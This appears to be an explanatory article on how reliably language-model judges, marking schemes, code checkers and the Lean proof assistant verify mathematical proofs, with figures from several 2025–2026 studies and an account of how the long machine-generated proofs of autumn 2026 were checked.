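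GPT-5's accuracy at judging proofs is close to human level. When two people labelled the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each person mislabels about 5% of proofs. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released only four months before GPT-5, scored 61.4%. It would have scored 64% by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of them were correct. Unlike most of the better judges, GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers.

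Training also helps. After Dekoninck and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on human verdicts, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The gain was smaller on proofs from other sources.

### University mathematics and false statements

Gonzalez and colleagues tested language models as judges of proofs for 272 harder problems, at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote the proofs, and 48 experts graded them. Seven models graded the same proofs using marking schemes that the experts had revised. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

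| Judge | Share of failed proofs that it passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% |

These false acceptance rates are high for judges with marking schemes. GPT-5 can have accepted at most about 17% of the incorrect competition proofs, even if all its mistakes were wrong acceptances. The rates may be higher here partly because the experts failed any proof with a real error, including proofs that scored 0.75 because the error was isolated, and these are hard to tell from good proofs.

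The format may have contributed too. The judges had to return a score with no other text and explain it only afterwards, so a model without hidden reasoning could not work through the proof before scoring it. But in other runs, Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write a critique, and these judges often described a serious flaw but still gave a passing or overly generous score.

The judges' leniency varied by subject. Several gave too many points in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. Some graded complex analysis proofs more strictly than the experts did; specialists in that field accept standard steps without seeing them written out. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, but not GPT-5.2 Pro, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of about 0.16.

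Some of the statements the models had to prove were false. In one algebra problem, a model's attempted proof of such a statement relied on a property that polynomials in two variables don't have. The experts gave this proof 0, but nearly every judge gave such proofs 0.9. Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions were equivalent to a third, which isn't true. When a model answered with a counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 accepted it as valid but deducted a quarter of the marks because the problem had asked for a proof.

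The judges' instructions to grade exclusively by the marking scheme partly explain these results. A scheme for proving a false statement is a faulty reference, and a judge that follows it will reward the wrong work. The instructions do less to explain why GPT-5.2 Pro gave a quarter or half of the marks to several submissions containing only the problem and an error message.

GPT-5.2 Pro dates from late 2025, and the best models have since become much better at mathematics. Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging solutions, so the leading models of late 2026 probably accept fewer faulty proofs, though these figures don't show how many fewer.

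### Errors that step-by-step checks miss

In theory, a verifier can check a proof by testing each small step. This would miss some of the errors that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, because no individual step is wrong. One problem involved a graph construction that works only if the graph is connected. All five models left out this assumption, and the experts gave them half marks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of the proofs 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound".

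In another case, the task was to prove a fact about prime numbers without using the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. Some proofs assumed the theorem or a consequence of it. Each step in such a proof may follow from the ones before, but the proof assumes what the problem was meant to establish. To notice this, a verifier has to compare the proof's assumptions, including unstated ones, with those the problem allows. Earlier tests found that models are bad at noticing what a text leaves out.

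An error's importance also depends on which later conclusions need the faulty step, so checking that step alone can't settle how much the error matters. Ma and colleagues examined cases in which their best judge differed from the experts by at least two points. The judge sometimes treated a broken central argument as a small gap in the explanation. It also rewarded proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme even though their main claims were false. In other cases it was too harsh, for instance because it counted one flaw twice or penalised a harmless early slip.

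Dividing verification into stages has had mixed results. Ma and colleagues had models first give a verdict and list the errors in a proof, then use that list to score the proof. The average scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini, a smaller model, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. Perhaps o3 already organised its reasoning well, and the extra stage committed it to a hasty first verdict. Having the models criticise their own assessments before giving a final score hardly helped either model.

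Developers also train process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) for the finding that these models often accept a bad step when the final answer looks right. The step scores then depend partly on the answer, so they aren't the separate local checks that the theory requires.

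### How much an acceptance is worth

How far to trust an accepted answer depends on the verifier and on how many of the answers were correct to begin with. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Here is what happens to 10,000 answers of varying quality:

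| Correct at the start | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,850 | 1,400 | 67% |
| 500 (5%) | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |

The verifier is equally good in both cases, but a third of the answers it accepts are wrong in the first case and four-fifths are wrong in the second. In practice, the share may be higher than in the second row, because people often use verifiers on hard problems, where wrong answers may also be harder to detect.

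In the first case, accepting every correct answer would raise the 67% only to 68%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 80%. When most answers are wrong, a verifier's ability to reject wrong answers matters far more than its ability to accept correct ones. Gonzalez and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues (2025) in which judges accepted more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 30% of the solutions were correct, about 35% of those accepted by a judge with roughly these rates would be correct.

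The same calculation applies to GPT-5.2 Pro's grading of university proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. Since it passed 38% of the faulty ones, about 17% of the proofs it passed were faulty. If only 10% of the proofs had been sound and GPT-5.2 Pro had still passed the same shares of sound and faulty proofs, about 79% of the proofs it passed would have been faulty.

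Someone who knows a verifier's two rates can also work backwards from the share of answers it accepts, A, to the share that are really correct:

c = (A − f) / (t − f)

For instance, if the verifier in the table accepts 42.5% of the answers, then 30% of all the answers are correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates to estimate a model's accuracy, and can let them vary between kinds of output. It reports that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or use rougher corrections. Methods that account for a judge's errors can correct an average, but they can't identify which answers the judge wrongly accepted.

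Repeating a check helps less than it would if the verifier's errors were independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. With independent errors, two acceptances in a row would raise the 67% to 91%. Dekoninck and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times on each proof and took the majority verdict, which raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.8%. If its errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 95%, and mistakes in the human labels would account for most of the remaining 5%.

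### Checking one's own answers

A model that checks its own work is especially likely to repeat a mistake, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The verifier in the table has a gain of 37 percentage points in the first case (67% minus 30%) and 15 in the second.

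Verifier gain predicts how much accuracy improves if a model keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. In tests with up to ten attempts per question, actual improvements closely followed the predictions.

Lu and colleagues then found that models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. Better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own.

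This result is partly arithmetic, since a model that already gets 90% of questions right can gain at most 10 percentage points by checking itself, while a weaker model's answers leave more room for improvement. The few mistakes a strong model makes may also be unusually hard for any verifier to spot.

The first objection applies less to Dekoninck and colleagues' results, because they measured the accuracy of the verdicts. Three of the four models they compared were worst at judging their own proofs. For example, o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. The fourth model, Qwen3, was best at judging its own.

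Many recent models check their work while they solve a problem, so a second check adds little. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models. They found such phrases in 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

It is unclear whether a marking scheme stops models from favouring their own proofs. After accounting for the quality of the proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges with marking schemes hardly favoured their own model family. The largest effect was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Ma and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.4 points out of 7, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, but did not over-score o3's.

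### Choosing among several candidates

A verifier can also help by choosing the best of several attempts, which only requires ranking them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of tied scores, which leave a judge unable to rank the attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, which tests agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of pairs.

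Their method uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score, which an ordinary judge throws away. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the method records 4.4, whereas an ordinary judge would just record 4. In general, with p(v) for the probability of score v,

expected score = Σ p(v) · v

In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One attempt compared the new results with the old ones on the real database. The other attempt skipped this check and failed. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. With expected scores on a 20-point scale, the correct attempt won 77 times and lost 23. The model's uncertainty contained useful information, but using it also led to wrong choices, which the ordinary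 judge had not made.

Repeating the evaluation and splitting it into separate criteria brought small gains. Over many pairs of attempts, averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The three criteria were whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and ran without errors. Using only one of them gave at most 76.4% accuracy, while combining all three gave 78.3%.

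Kwok and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 try each task five times and used their method to choose one attempt, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and weaker model, as the verifier. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the chosen attempt succeeded 86.5% of the time. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. A model can therefore sometimes improve a stronger model's results by choosing among its attempts, even if the weaker model is unlikely to do the tasks as well itself.

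Studies conflict on whether comparing candidates in pairs works better than scoring them one at a time. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. On average, 26% of the proofs were correct. The chosen proof was correct 36% of the time when o4-mini assessed the proofs separately and 47% of the time when it compared them in pairs.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite with 16 attempts per problem. Their method, which takes the median of five scores, chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points out of 7 and beat tournaments of paired comparisons. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. A judge that only labelled each proof correct or incorrect chose proofs that averaged 2.48, because it couldn't rank the attempts at each problem.

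The results may disagree because Ma and colleagues' judge had a marking scheme when it scored the proofs and Dekoninck and colleagues' judge did not. Without a scheme, a second proof at least gives the judge something to compare the first with.

No ranking could have helped on the 7.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks where all five of GPT-5.5's attempts failed.

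## How checking systems combine models, references and proof checkers

Many checking systems don't leave the whole job to one model. They bring in a trusted solution, a program that does calculations, or a proof checker such as Lean, and give the model the rest. The designs differ in who does the inference and who does the comparison:

| Design | Inference | Comparison | What can still go wrong |
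|---|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme | Its author, once per problem | A model matches each submission to the listed steps | The scheme is wrong or omits a valid approach |
| Running code or tests | A computer | A computer matches results to expected results | The tests miss the case that matters |
| Self-contained steps | A model, one short step at a time | A model matches the rewritten argument to the original | The model overlooks an error or alters the argument |
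| Formal proof | A proof checker | A person or model matches the formal statement to the intended one | The formal statement means something else |

### Marking schemes and tests

Marking schemes made judges' scores much more accurate in the tests above, but judges also repeat a scheme's mistakes. When a model derives the scheme from trusted solutions, as in *RefGrader*, the grading still depends on a model's inference, but a person can review one scheme more easily than hundreds of verdicts.

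When a checker runs a program, the computer does the inference and the comparison is trivial, but someone still has to decide what to run. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, distinguishes two things that people may take a "pass" to mean. With C for the set of proposed answers and P for the condition they should meet:

- **Correctness:** every c in C satisfies P.
- **Completeness:** every x that satisfies P is in C.

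In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the unknown a could be 0 or 2, but the model proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the condition and accepted the answer. Substitution can't reveal the missing 0 because it tests only the values the model proposed. An algebra program reveals the omission by solving the condition itself and comparing its solutions with the model's.

A checker can also be given the wrong question. Yin built a system in which a language model splits a problem into subproblems and solves them, an algebra program checks the results, and the model combines them. The algebra program passed all 42 of its own tests, but on 20 problems the whole system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs. A language model working alone got all 20 right every time.

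Most of the variation came from how the model split the problem into subproblems. When the model posed a wrong subproblem, the program still confirmed the answer to it, even though that answer did not address the original problem. The model could also change a result when it combined the parts after the program had finished. In one case it gave the range of a parameter as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and only an extra check on the final answer caught the error.

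The samples are small, and the problems were so easy for the model that no checker could have raised its score. These results don't show how much checking helps on hard problems, where a model has even more chances to split the work wrongly.

Tests that a model writes for its own code have a similar weakness, since both may reflect the same misreading of the task. Yin notes that Meta filters model-written tests before accepting them.

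### Pseudo-Formalization

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, also split an argument into pieces, but they compare the pieces with the original. Their format has the structure of a formal proof but is written in ordinary language. Each piece, called a module, contains premises, a conclusion, and a short proof.

The argument about Ilse's permit would take two modules. In the first, the premises are that Ilse is a contractor on Site A and that every contractor there reports to Mara, and the conclusion is that Ilse reports to Mara. The second cites the first and adds the premise that everyone who reports to Mara needs a permit, and its conclusion is that Ilse needs one.

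The method has four stages, and the same model can carry out all of them:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as modules and records which ones each module relies on. These links may not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments. The model can then compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences.
2. **Block verification.** The model checks each module separately. It sees that module, any premises the module inherits from the section around it, and the premises and conclusions of the modules it cites. It takes the cited conclusions as given, but has to check that their premises hold where the proof uses them.
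3. **Calibration.** The model reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, given how strict the user wants it to be.
4. **Repetition.** The system runs several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

The second stage applies the idea that a written proof needs only local checks. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if the modules stay short, a transformer of fixed size can check a proof of n modules in a number of calls proportional to n, without reading more text per call as n grows. Limiting the text per call matters because models tend to get worse as their input gets longer. The third stage deals with how much an error matters to the whole proof, which local checks can't settle.

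One olympiad proof shows how the format can expose an error. An early proposition established that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this as proof of a stronger claim, that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but breaks the second. The two statements were far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten version put the proposition next to the step that misused it, so the model only had to compare them.

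Barkallah and colleagues tested the method against a judge that reads the whole proof at once. On 200 model-written proofs for competition problems, both found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

The second test used GPT-5.4 mini to check 100 arXiv mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected errors, 109 in total. Pseudo-Formalization found more errors than the ordinary judge did, but each method still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched none of the known errors. Some of those objections may have been right, since authors disclose only the errors they know about. But an objection counted as a success if it pointed to the right lemma, even if the reason was wrong.

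In the third test, a checker also had to give the right reason for rejecting a proof. The test used 16 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof, a set of research problems contributed by mathematicians. Expert referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. With GPT-5.5, one run of Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors and one run of the ordinary judge found 54%. About a quarter of each method's objections matched nothing the referees had reported. Pseudo-Formalization found only about three more errors than the ordinary judge, so this test is weak evidence by itself, though its result agrees with that of the larger test.

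As with GPT-5's verdicts on competition proofs, repetition helped only a little, raising the 66% to 71%. All the runs used the same rewritten proof, so if an error disappeared in translation, probably none of them could detect it. Requiring every run to accept a proof also increases false rejections. If each run independently rejects 5% of sound proofs, eight runs together will reject about a third of them.

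Much of the benefit may come from the rewriting itself. On the competition proofs, the method still did better than the ordinary judge when the model graded the whole rewritten proof at once. The method did worse when it skipped the comparison with the original proof. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful translation is hard to produce, and suggest training models to write modular proofs from the start.

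### Checking from both ends

A step-by-step check starts from what the solution contains, so it can overlook what the solution lacks. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, add a second check that starts from the end. Their verifier has two roles:

- The forward agent begins with the problem's premises and asks whether each step is enough to justify the next.
- The backward agent begins with the final answer and works back to the problem, asking whether the solution meets every condition.

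Each agent plans its checks, carries them out and gives a verdict of true or false. It can write and run Python programs while checking, so Python does the arithmetic instead of the model. Each agent's score is the probability that the model assigns to "true", and the system combines the two scores. The backward agent has a list of conditions to look for, which should help it find omissions for the same reason that listing the facts of a medical consultation did.

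Zhang and colleagues used reference answers to train a verifier that works without them. They collected problems with known answers, had a model write eight solutions to each, and discarded the problems on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A model then played both roles on the remaining solutions, and the researchers kept only the checks that ended in the right verdict. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 15,000 of these checks. In a second stage with 50,000 more examples, the model received +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A right verdict received the same reward even if the reasoning behind it was bad.

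Zhang and colleagues used the verifier to choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its choice was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the original Qwen3-4B. On a harder competition with 30 problems, the verifier chose a right solution for 16 and the original model for 11. A process reward model with 7 billion weights did better than the verifier on GSM8K, a set of school problems, with 95.4% right against 93.3%.

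Either agent alone did nearly as well as the two together. The verifier beat the original model even without Python. The full verifier wrote about three times as much text per check as the original model. The results measure how well the verifier ranks solutions, which is easier than deciding whether a single solution is right.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker verifies the inferences so that the model doesn't have to. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, regardless of the proof's length or author. This assumes that Lean itself works properly, and it has had at least one bug that undermined the guarantee. Lean also can't confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended, which requires comparing two texts.

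*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, presents two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Nobody could prove that version, so a completed proof gives some protection against misstatements, but only those that make the statement false. If the author had accidentally restricted the theorem to n = 4, the statement would be true and provable, but the proof would establish only a case that Fermat settled himself. The Dafny routine that guaranteed only an integer had the same flaw.

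A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the problem in a two-line formal statement of Fermat's theorem. Other statements depend on terms that Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not yet define. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines of extra code. Comparing such a statement with the informal original takes a long chain of inferences, because the reader has to trace its terms through definitions that build on other definitions.

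The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by humans, produced a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

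Lean can check all of those lines, but people have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the theorem's statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to that author, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Leaving a group off the list would make the classification false, so no proof could succeed.

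Benchmarks such as CriticLeanBench (2025) measure how well language models tell correct Lean versions of mathematical statements from incorrect ones. Mismatches also occur in published work. OpenAI's release of October 2026 included about 290 results with Lean code, and Xena found that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Although OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, a reader who assumed that any result with Lean code had been checked would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

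Models may be unreliable at this job because, in other comparisons, they detect additions and alterations much more readily than omissions. A formal statement that is too weak usually omits something, such as a case or a condition on the object it describes.

### How people checked the proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Lean had already checked the proof's inference. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra what a central component of the proof was supposed to achieve, and it put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

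Xena reported that, by 12 November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the informal ones for many of the papers in that release, though its author had no reason to expect the comparisons to fail. Checking that the code compiles can also take some effort. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

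People compared the statements much more closely for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof before its release. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof matches the informal account. Six days later, the committee announced that it was putting the proof online, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

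In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The comparison showed that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. The construction had been sound from the start, but Lean's check of the first theorem had not shown that it was Yang–Mills theory.

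The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that no proof checker would detect. The committee then released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of.

Human authors did more of the reasoning in an October 2026 paper on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. This problem closely resembles Match3. An Anthropic model found a faster method than experts had thought possible, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof for the paper. Simplifying a proof requires working out what each part is for, so in rewriting it they also checked the argument and what it establishes.

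These results show that AI systems can produce extremely long valid arguments. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean code at 17.4 million lines. If a system made uncorrected errors independently, at an average rate of one per million lines, a text of that length would be error-free about once in 36 million attempts. Lean makes such lengths possible because it rejects faulty steps and the models can try again.

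The finished proof leaves out the failed steps and abandoned attempts, so it reveals little about how often the models are right before anyone checks. OpenAI says that for some First Proof problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". OpenAI did measure a success rate on another problem, a geometry conjecture that one of its models had disproved. It says it first verified the proof, then tested how often its models succeed with different amounts of computation. But this problem isn't typical, because a model had already solved it.

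The papers in the October release that came without Lean code give a rough indication of the error rate. By 12 November there were about 400 of them, and their authors had retracted three because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only the mistakes that readers had found in five weeks, when hardly anyone had yet understood the papers.
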